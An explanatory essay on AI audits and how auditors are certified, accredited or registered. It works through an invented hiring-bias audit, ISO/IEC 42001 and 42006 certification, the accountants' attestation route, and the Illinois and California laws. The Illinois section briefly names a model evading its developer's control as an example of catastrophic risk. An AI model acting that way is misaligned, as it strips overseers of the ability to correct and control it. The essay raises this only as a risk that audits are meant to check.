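# Guidelines for AI audits and auditor certification

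## What an AI audit is and how an auditor comes to be trusted

An AI audit assesses an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard or a company's public commitment. A company may audit itself, but most of the current debate concerns audits by outsiders. Regulators, customers and insurers seldom see how a developer trains or tests its systems, and they have good reason to discount what it reports about its own products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that publishing more information would not solve this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Outside auditors therefore have to examine these systems on the public's behalf, and the public needs reasons to trust them.

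Much of the vocabulary of AI audits is older than AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain the terms that inspectors and certifiers use for everything from coffee pots to food safety. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses ISO's definition of an audit as a "systematic, independent, documented process" for gathering information and judging objectively how far it shows that requirements are met. Under the current edition of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the thing being examined can be a product, a process, a claim, a person, an organisation or some combination of these. That breadth suits AI, because problems can start in a model, the software around it or the company's habits,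 but it leaves open which of these an auditor should examine.

### What an audit is not

People apply the word "audit" to many things, from newspaper investigations to a company's own pre-release checks, so some boundaries help.

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does: how many medical questions it answers correctly, say, or how often it complies with a dangerous request. It produces a measurement, and someone still has to decide whether the measurement is good enough, and by what yardstick. An auditor can use evaluations as evidence. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, for the analysis of organisations as well as systems, and reserve "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. A frontier AI audit, in their sense, includes both.)

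In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find its weak points. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes this as the work of outside researchers, though companies also run their own red teams. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one proves little, and neither shows whether the company has followed a given rule.

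Companies usually conduct their own impact assessments, which have open-ended results, such as a ranked list of the harms a system might cause. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes audits from these assessments by requiring an audit to reach a determination, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on.

A certificate is a statement, and an audit is one way to check whether that statement is justified. ISO calls issuing such a statement "attestation", and attestation by an independent third party about a product, process, system or person is certification. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a page from a European data-infrastructure project, repeats ISO's caution that this assurance does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

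Audits also differ by who performs them. In a first-party audit, the company examines its own work. In a second-party audit, a customer examines it, as when an employer inspects a hiring tool before buying it. A third-party auditor belongs to neither side and has no interest as a user of the product. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* counts the work of outside contractors as self-assessment if robust safeguards against conflicts of interest are missing, so hiring an outside firm does not automatically make an audit third-party.

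Accountants add a distinction of their own, which turns on who does the measuring. Their rules for assurance work outside ordinary financial statements appear in the Financial Reporting Council's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020), the British version of an international standard. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, usually the company, measures the subject against the criteria, and the auditor concludes whether the result is free from material misstatement. In a direct engagement the auditor does the measuring. American accountants have had a standard for direct work since AICPA's *Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 21* (2020), under which the company need not measure anything first. (The accountants' "attestation" is thus a kind of audit work, while ISO's is the issuing of a statement. Readers who move between the two literatures should expect some confusion.)

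According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, direct work by the auditor protects better against rubber-stamping, while checking the company's own evidence is more efficient for large audits of companies that already have internal audit teams. But an auditor who relies on the company's evidence must notice what the company has left out.

### An invented audit, step by step

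Suppose a company sells a model that decides which job applicants get an interview, and a rule requires the interview rate for women to be at least 80% of the rate for men. The company claims its model complies. By the company's own count, the model selected 1,800 of 6,000 men (30%) and 1,040 of 4,000 women (26%) over the past year. Dividing 26 by 30 gives a ratio of 0.87, which is above the required 0.80.

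The auditor begins by fixing the scope and the criteria. This means deciding which version of the model to audit, for which jobs and over which months, and whether "selected" means invited to an interview or eventually hired. These choices can change the result, because the same tool can pass when judged on interviews and fail when judged on hires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* derives criteria for New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools. These criteria require the company to define the tool, the dataset, the demographic groups and the favourable outcome, and to justify its choice of outcome.

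The auditor then gathers evidence, starting with the company's data and its calculation. The auditor reads them, interviews the staff who produced them, and checks them, for instance by watching an engineer rerun the calculation and by comparing the data with the system's logs. Here the logs show that the company's data counts twenty of the selected men twice. The company also left out 400 women because an engineer thought their applications were incomplete, but the logs show that the model had rejected them at an early stage.

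The auditor must now judge whether these errors are material. The Financial Reporting Council's standard defines a misstatement as any difference, deliberate or accidental, between the reported result and the proper one, including omissions. A misstatement is material if it could change what a reader of the report would decide. Removing the duplicates leaves 1,780 of 5,980 men, or 29.8%, which barely changes the ratio. Restoring the missing women gives 1,040 of 4,400, or 23.6%. With both corrections the ratio falls to 0.79 and the model fails, so the omission is material but the duplicates are not. If the rule had set its threshold at 70%, the auditor might have done no more than note the same omission.

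The auditor then drafts a report, and the company may correct errors of fact in it but may not negotiate the conclusion. The published report names the model version, the period, the criteria and the methods, and gives a finding on each criterion and an overall opinion. How much a reader can rely on that opinion depends on the level of assurance the two sides agreed at the start. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether it found anything that suggests a material misstatement. If the company had refused to release the logs, and the auditor could not reach an adequate conclusion without them, the Financial Reporting Council's standard would have required the auditor to disclaim a conclusion or, where the law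 allows, to withdraw.

In a direct examination, the auditor would have calculated the ratio from the applicant records instead of using the company's figure. The auditor would probably have found the 400 women sooner, but would still have relied on records the company chose to supply. With either method, the finding covers only what the criteria cover, so nobody has learned whether the model picks good employees or how it treats disabled applicants. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks.

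### The chain of trust

A reader of that report must trust the auditor instead of the company. The sociologist Michael Power called this a "regress of mistrust", in which suspicion passes from the organisation to its auditors, who then need auditors of their own.

Older industries use a chain of institutions to deal with the problem of who checks the auditors. First, a standards body writes the standard. ISO and the IEC, for example, have written ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs its work with AI. A certification body then audits companies against the standard and issues certificates. An accreditation body examines whether the certification body is competent and impartial. In Britain this is the national accreditation service, UKAS, which was piloting accreditation for certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001 when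 the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) was published. Bodies that certify management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and the accreditation bodies above them follow ISO/IEC 17011.

Accreditation bodies mostly check one another. Carnahan and Phelps explain that an accreditation body declares its own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, and its peers in other countries evaluate it. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, has overseen this worldwide since 1 January 2026, when it replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories. IAF's announcement, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2025), describes peer evaluation as the basis of confidence in the whole system. The chain of checks therefore ends with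 peers evaluating one another, unless a government steps in.

The chain can support trust in an auditor's competence and impartiality, but it cannot improve the standard the auditor tests against. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard for coffee pots covers the electrical safety of the cord but omits the heating element, so even a faultless test against it will not show that the pot is safe.

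Four ways of vouching for an auditor are easy to confuse, and the hiring case helps to separate them.

- **Certifying a person.** The individual who led the audit passes an examination, and an outside body certifies that she has the skills. ISO/IEC 17024 sets the requirements for bodies that issue such credentials. Her certificate tells a client little about how her firm handles conflicts of interest.
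- **Accrediting a firm.** A higher body examines the firm's competence, impartiality and procedures for a particular kind of work. Accreditation to certify management systems would not, on that account, qualify the firm to test hiring models.
- **Registering.** The firm enters its name on an official list. It may have to disclose its finances and methods and can lose its place for misconduct, but nobody need have tested its skill. Usage varies here. The UK government uses "professional registration" for something stricter, in which an authority assesses an individual's skill and experience against professional standards.
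- **Designating.** A government selects private bodies that meet its criteria for a particular task. The US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, has long done this with laboratories that test equipment: Carnahan and Phelps report that it requires compliance with two ISO/IEC standards, adds policies of its own and keeps auditing the laboratories afterwards.

### How the question reached AI

Outsiders were auditing algorithms well before anyone proposed to license auditors. American Airlines introduced a computerised booking system in the 1960s and extended it to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit then found that the system placed American's flights at the top of the search results, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told a Congressional investigation that the preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system in the first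 place". *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditing by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes this case and two later ones. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, rated Black defendants as more likely to reoffend than white ones, even after allowing for prior crimes, age, gender and actual reoffending. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, which the company later confirmed.

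Readers could check the COMPAS and Twitter findings without relying on credentials, because ProPublica published its method and anyone with a Twitter account could repeat the test by uploading two photographs. When the evidence is confidential, readers can't repeat the work and have to rely on whoever did it, so credentials begin to matter.

Policymakers began asking for AI audits before they had decided who was fit to perform them. New York City's law on hiring tools barred anyone with certain ties to a tool or its users from auditing it, but left auditors to work out most of their own procedures. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and it has since been a common reference for identifying and managing AI risks. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it.

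NTIA surveyed the field in March 2024 and listed the certification of AI auditors among the parts of the system "in need of development". It had heard good arguments for credentials from the American accountants' institute, which wanted licensing, ethical standards and independent inspection of auditors' work, and from ForHumanity, a non-profit that provides audit services, which wanted auditors to be liable for false assurance. But NTIA also noted that credentials that are too strict or too concentrated could shrink an already small supply of auditors. It suggested that openness about an audit's methods and goals might be the most important check on quality, whether or not auditors have credentials. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), a companion chapter from NTIA, reports that commenters disagreed over whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on criteria. Some feared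 "audit-washing", the use of a weak audit to make a system look safer than it is.

Two years later, in July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was still the lack of a robust framework for deciding who may conduct them and to what standards. The committee relied partly on a letter from trade associations that called the field "virtually non-existent". The associations had a motive to say so because they opposed an auditor bill, but NTIA had found much the same without that motive. California has since enacted an auditor registry and a framework for third-party verification, as CIO Dive and MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported. Illinois has ordered yearly audits of large frontier developers, and six companies have promised the White House that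 they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Five design questions

Some people want standards bodies and accreditors to certify auditors, while others prefer governments, a national technical agency or, for now, the companies that hire the auditors. They disagree on five questions about the audit itself.

Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) point out in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that an AI audit could examine the data, the model's development and testing, or the company's management, and that these call for different skills. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because a component that looks harmless can be part of a badly run organisation.

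An audit also needs criteria for passing. The hiring rule set a threshold of 80%, but there is no agreed threshold for AI systems in general. Faveri and colleagues ask whether it should be 50%, 80% or 81%.

Auditors also need access. The hypothetical auditor found the missing women only by seeing the logs. An auditor of a frontier model may need to examine its internals and training records and speak to the staff who made the decisions. Companies have commercial and security reasons to restrict all of this access.

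An auditor that owns no shares in the company it audits can still lack independence, because the company usually chooses the auditor, pays its fee, and can look for a more lenient firm the next year.

Trust in an auditor also depends on competence. Faveri and colleagues describe a shortage of qualified people and warn that rival credentialing programmes may compete by becoming cheaper and quicker. A lax examination would provide more auditors than a strict one, but it would certify people who might never have compared the company's data with the logs.

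## Standards bodies and accreditors should certify auditors

If issuers of rival AI auditor credentials compete by making them cheaper and quicker to get, somebody has to check the issuers. National accreditors already check certifiers of food safety, medical-device quality and information security, and much of the certification industry wants them to do the same for AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside assessments without defining who is qualified to perform them or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, but the complaint is fair. The accreditation system has written answers to both questions.

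The existing system is also large. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard. A new licensing agency would have to recruit assessors and develop procedures for complaints, appeals and sanctions. Accreditors already have both, and a government can rely on them with a one-sentence requirement. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) offers model wording that requires certificates to come from firms whose accreditor has signed Global ACI's international recognition arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope".

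Signatories accept one another's accreditations as technically equivalent, so a certificate issued in London should satisfy a customer in Delhi. This matters for AI because developers sell the same model in many countries and could otherwise face a separate audit in each. APAC (2026), the association of Asia-Pacific accreditors, lists AI management systems among the scopes it recognises, though not every member has necessarily signed up for them. The slogan of the British accreditor UKAS, "Accredited once, accepted everywhere", seems a little optimistic in practice. BSI (2026), a British certifier, advertises that it was the first to hold accreditation for AI management systems from UKAS, the Dutch accreditor RvA and the American accreditor ANAB, and it would have had little reason to seek all three if one were enough everywhere.

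Supporters also value having separate bodies write standards, certify companies and accredit certifiers, because a company cannot simply persuade its certifier to soften the standard. But some corporate groups combine these roles. BSI is both a certifier and Britain's national standards body, and national bodies help draft ISO standards. ANAB, which accredits certifiers, is a wholly owned subsidiary of the American National Standards Institute, according to ControlCase, one of the certifiers it accredits. The separation therefore depends partly on organisations keeping these roles apart internally.

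Finally, an accreditor can suspend or withdraw a bad certifier's accreditation. UKAS's *Organisations under sanction* (2026), updated weekly, publicly lists organisations that have lost accreditation or had it suspended. In late October 2026 it included a testing laboratory in Ilkeston whose accreditation UKAS had withdrawn that month. ANAB's *Management Systems Certification Bodies Directory* has similar categories, with a note that some withdrawals are voluntary. Accredited certification of AI management systems is about two years old, so it is too early to know how readily accreditors would use this power against a large AI certifier.

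### The standards and who applies them

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general requirements for any firm that certifies management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 plans its work with AI, carries out the plan, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) says the main duties at the planning stage are to assess risks and to assess the impact of any system that could seriously affect individuals or society. An annex, which *LAAF* (2026) summarises, offers controls for policy, roles, impact assessment, system life cycles, data, transparency and dealings with third parties. The company records the controls it has chosen in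 a "statement of applicability". The standard does not set a pass mark for models. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* points out that the definition of a high or unacceptable risk has to come from the context, a contract or the law.

Accreditors then assess the certifiers. NABCB, India's accreditor, uses a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, which reproduces ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 clause by clause. Beside each clause, the certifier lists the procedure that meets it, and NABCB's assessors mark whether they agree. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* also lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements, and SAC's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* shows that Singapore's accreditor started from the final draft before publication. Accreditors also observe certifiers' audits, as UKAS was doing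 in Britain, the United States, China and India in September 2025.

### A certification from application to renewal

Suppose the hiring-software company from the invented audit wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Under the clauses in NABCB's form, the company first tells a certifier what it wants certified, which processes it outsources and whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certifier can decline the job, and must check that it has the skills to do it. It must also check that the proposed scope covers all the significant processes and risks of the AI system, so the company could not leave out the team that prepares the training data.

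Before the audit, the certifier asks the company whether any records, source code or raw data are off limits. If the certifier cannot audit adequately without them, it must tell the company that the audit cannot take place until the two sides arrange access. The company also learns the auditors' names in advance and may object to them for a valid reason.

Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents. The auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability to see whether the system makes sense on paper and whether the company is ready for a full audit. They write a report, and the certifier decides whether to go on to the full audit.

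In stage 2 the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and sample records. If company policy requires a bias test before each release, they might pick several releases and ask for the test results. When they find a failing, they record the specific requirement the company didn't meet and the evidence. They may not suggest the cause or the remedy, since that would make them consultants. At the closing meeting they must remind the company that they looked only at a sample.

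People who took no part in the audit make the certification decision. The certifier must verify that any major failing has been corrected before it grants the certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor failing, the certifier only needs to accept a plan to correct it.

The certificate normally lasts three years. The first surveillance audit comes within 12 months, and there must be at least one in each calendar year except the year of renewal. These audits are narrower than the original and concentrate on past failings, complaints, internal audits and changes to the system. The company must report major changes without delay, and the certifier can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. A company that refuses its surveillance audits, or persistently fails to meet the standard, faces suspension and then withdrawal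 of its certificate. Otherwise, a full recertification audit in the third year starts the cycle again.

Amazon Web Services has been through the first part of this cycle. It announced an accredited certificate covering four named AI services in November 2024, and reported a surveillance audit with no findings a year later. Annual audits are reasonable for a management system, which changes slowly. A year is very long for the models themselves, because Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can mislead within days or weeks of a change. ISO/IEC 42006 directs certifiers to adapt their surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems, but the fixed minimum is still one visit a year.

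### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

The additions concern the auditors' experience, their independence and the time they spend. ISO/IEC requires each auditor to have a university-level education or equivalent, at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of AI-related work. Each must also have completed 24 hours of training and, in the past five years, ten days of auditing or three management-system audits. Everyone on the team must understand basic AI concepts and the client's sector. The team as a whole must know about machine learning, bias, data quality and risk management, and be able to trace a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed.

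One year of AI-related work is a modest requirement. It may well be enough to judge whether a bank keeps proper records of its credit model, but it would not equip someone to judge whether a frontier developer's tests for dangerous capabilities are sound. The criteria don't require auditors to show that skill. During a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, lead auditors may also count three information-security audits in place of three AI audits.

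The rules on independence are stricter, although the client still chooses and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already forbids certifiers from selling management-system consultancy. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier also may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or perform their internal audits under another name. It may not outsource the audit. Its insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, must be proportionate to the client's turnover, which could make the largest AI developers expensive to take on as clients.

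An annex to the standard gives certifiers a method for calculating the minimum length of an audit. The auditors can divide the time among themselves but cannot reduce the total, and they must add time if they need to evaluate corrections. This helps prevent cheap certificates, because the easiest way for a certifier to undercut a rival is to spend fewer days on site.

### How many certifiers hold accreditation

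There seems to be no published worldwide total of accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. Sensiba, an American accounting firm that also certifies, reports that ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba in May 2025. The earliest certifiers therefore entered the market before ISO/IEC 42006, which sets AI-specific rules for certifiers, was published. ANAB has since accredited DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026), ControlCase (August 2026), Perry Johnson Registrars and BSI.

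In Britain, UKAS gave its first accreditation to BSI. LRQA has followed, and so has ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for TUV UK also includes AI management systems. Together with ANAB's six, that makes nine certifiers, and Desai's description of Schellman's work as accredited suggests a tenth. The number is almost certainly higher, since UKAS alone had seven certifiers near the end of its process and twelve more applying in September 2025. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* now describes the pilot as complete and applications as open. Capacity is growing, but it is small next to the number of companies that use AI.

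### The accountants' route

An accountant's professional licence is another way to vouch for an auditor. The accountant works under the profession's rules on evidence and independence and gives an opinion on a company's claim. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with the American institute, AICPA, that presents accountants as "uniquely positioned" to close the trust gap. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports one of the paper's arguments, that other services called assurance do not follow the same professional standards. California's new auditor law partly exempts accountants.

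In the hiring case, the company's managers might claim that in 2026 they tested every version of the model for bias before releasing it. An accountant would sample the releases, look for the test records and conclude whether the claim was free from material misstatement. American accountants call this an examination if it gives reasonable assurance and a review if it gives limited assurance. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* explains that the two may differ in how much evidence the accountant needs rather than in the kind of evidence.

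An accountant's report can tell a reader more than a certificate does, because it covers a specific claim about a specific period. A certifier working under ISO/IEC 17021-1 must confirm on request whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but gives the audit report to the client and keeps the details confidential. Accountants also habitually insist on records. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records that companies make at the time.

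But the accountants' bodies concede that suitable criteria for AI are lacking, and licensing accountants does not create them. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* describes a workaround in which the vendor first considers its own risks and what it wants to guard against, which helps determine the criteria. One practitioner calls this "scope negotiation". A careful, honest accountant could therefore follow every professional rule and still give an opinion on a question that the client had made easy.

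Licensing hasn't removed the pressure to work fast, either. Many accountants sell SOC 2 reports, which cover a service company's controls over matters such as security. In Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement*, accountants warn that the push for high-volume SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity. The journal also reports that AICPA has issued guidance to help peer reviewers find weak SOC 2 work. The profession is at least checking its own work, but accountants face much the same temptation to rush as certifiers do.

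AICPA is now trying to add technical tests. It has joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, to pair SOC 2 examinations with certification to AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. Desai notes that this includes retesting the agents every quarter. According to Journal of Accountancy, the service is in a pilot and should launch fully in early 2027.

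### Orderly process and safe behaviour

Critics of the ISO route object that a company can manage its AI in an orderly way and still release a harmful system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that a certificate shows that an organisation has a documented, audited process for AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The hiring company could earn its certificate with a sensible fairness policy, a trained team and full test records, even if its model failed the 80% rule. The auditors would discover the 400 missing women only if their sample happened to reveal them.

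Supporters reply that a management-system certificate was never meant to stand alone, and the standards support them. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that the audit is not a legal compliance audit. Evidence about a company's processes also adds to what a test of the model can show. A good test result describes one version on one day, and it may have little bearing on the next version if the company has no reliable way to control changes. An auditor may also find problems that a benchmark would not reveal, such as staff skipping safety reviews under deadline pressure.

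*CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a method for making the division explicit for AI in physical systems such as robotaxis. The method starts from each ISO/IEC 42001 finding and adds a separate diagnosis of how well the actual system is protected, leaving the original finding unchanged. The paper applies the method retrospectively to an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. This can illustrate how the two judgements differ, but it cannot show that the extra diagnosis would have prevented the incident.

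The reply describes the standards accurately but is less convincing about how the industry presents them. When UKAS announced BSI's accreditation, it described ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for governing AI responsibly, "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent" and in line with good practice. DEKRA's announcement promised to help customers demonstrate "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". A buyer who reads only the announcements could easily mistake the certificate for a product guarantee, which ISO/IEC 42006 forbids it to be. If certification is one part of a larger scheme, somebody has to provide the other parts and tell buyers that those parts are missing.

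### European standards and product certification

European standards could supply some of those parts once they are finished. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) stresses that a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the Act. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting the harmonised standards, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* expects some of them to adopt ISO/IEC texts with European changes. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system would then have done much of the work, but it would not get the presumption. Europe also does not leave the approval of auditors to standards bodies and accreditors alone, because notified bodies,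 the firms that may check certain high-risk products under the Act, need a government's designation as well.

Product certification comes closer to what the critics want. ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for firms that certify products, processes and services, just as ISO/IEC 17021-1 does for firms that certify management systems. According to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), certifiers can build management-system certification into a wider scheme for AI products. Such a scheme can reuse the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006. The hiring company could then have its management system audited once and each model tested against a fairness threshold.

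But ISO/IEC 17065 is a standard for certifiers, and it contains no fairness threshold or any other definition of acceptable AI, so somebody has to write the tests. The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, shows what they might look like. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes it as a detailed questionnaire about a single system's technical characteristics and operation, which an assessor uses to gather evidence and argue that the system is trustworthy. It is useful for companies that assess themselves, but Fraunhofer finished it before the AI Act reached its final form. AIUC-1 is a commercial attempt at something similar for AI agents.

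For frontier models, Brundage and colleagues want a dedicated accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. They also propose an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The new body's board would have significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Existing accreditors could perhaps run the accreditation programme, since they already accredit testing laboratories and certifiers. They would need to recruit people who can judge frontier evaluations, and ISO/IEC 42006 would give them little help in choosing those people.

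### The certifiers' commercial interest

Many of those who make this case would earn money if it succeeded. FM Business Daily's *LRQA expands digital trust capabilities with ISO 42001 certification* (2025) reports that LRQA expects £200 million in combined revenue from AI, digital assurance and cybersecurity by 2030, at least a fifth of the group's total. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) links BSI's accreditation to a growing audit market. Accreditors also charge fees, and ANAB's fee schedule includes ISO/IEC 42001. Accountants have a financial interest too, and some firms would gain from either route. Schellman, for example, describes itself as a top-50 accountancy firm and sells both SOC reports and ISO certificates.

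This is a reason to discount the sellers' claims about what certification achieves, but it doesn't weaken the rules on conflicts of interest or audit time, which anyone can read. Independent evidence is scarce. *LAAF* calls the evidence on adoption thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. In AWS's surveillance audit, the certifier found nothing wrong with the company's management system. To learn whether certified companies release safer systems, somebody would have to compare their incident records with those of similar uncertified companies.

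## Governments should register or designate private auditors

An accreditor can withdraw a careless certifier's accreditation, but it cannot order a developer to undergo an audit or bar an auditor that never sought accreditation. A government can do both. Supporters of public registration or designation want governments to vet auditors wherever the law requires an audit. They argue that a developer that needs a report to satisfy a statute may prefer a quick and friendly auditor, while a hospital worried about its diagnostic software has good reason to hire a thorough one. The people the statute protects do not choose the auditor and may never see the full report, so they need someone answerable to them to decide who can do the work.

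Under this approach, private firms still carry out the audits. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's SB 813, argued that private verifiers can revise their methods as the technology changes and put technical experts in charge of them. It also predicted a "race to the top", in which companies would seek verification to gain an advantage over competitors. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised having a public body set the criteria and private firms apply them.

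Some opponents have strengthened the case by saying what they expect of an auditor. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the trade associations that called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" asked in their letter for certified expertise, a duty of confidentiality, clear standards and legal consequences for misconduct. Only a government can impose these requirements on everyone who sells audits, because a professional body can impose them only on its members.

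Two states have enacted parts of such a system. Illinois has mandated audits but has not decided who approves the auditors. California has passed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires any audits.

### Illinois requires an annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit of "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The hiring-software company from the invented audit would be far outside its scope. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large developers, and the only one to add a yearly independent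 audit. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor mainly reports whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities,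 the security of unreleased models and the risks of models that the company uses internally.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and explain any material departure from the requirements. But developers write their own frameworks and choose their own thresholds, so a company could pass by complying with an undemanding framework. The required audit also doesn't cover the duty in Section 15 to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. It deals with incidents only through the developer's commitments in its framework about how it will respond to them.

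The Act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier-model safety. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Accounting has a published body of "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI safety has no equivalent, and the Act does not name a substitute such as ISO/IEC 42006.

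Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. If officials ask for access to the report, they too get a version with redactions. The developer has to keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and five years afterwards, but the Act gives nobody outside the company a right to read it. (Another clause exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected that officials would sometimes obtain one.)

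No official or professional body assesses an auditor's competence before the audit. Illinois will keep a public list of large frontier developers, who must file disclosure statements and pay fees, but no list of auditors. The developer chooses the auditor and judges its competence.

The Attorney General could challenge that choice afterwards. A developer that fails to have an audit "as required" faces a civil penalty, and a court might agree that an audit by an unqualified firm did not count. But this would be a slow way to discover that an auditor lacked the necessary skills, and the penalty would fall on the developer, because the Act sets none for auditors. The penalty would also be small, since the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the revenue that brings a company under the Act.

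MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise the law depends on. The Act makes no one responsible for building it.

### California will register auditors

California's AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029, according to the enacted text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. If the agency doesn't open the registry until the deadline, auditors will have to register that same day or stop conducting covered audits.

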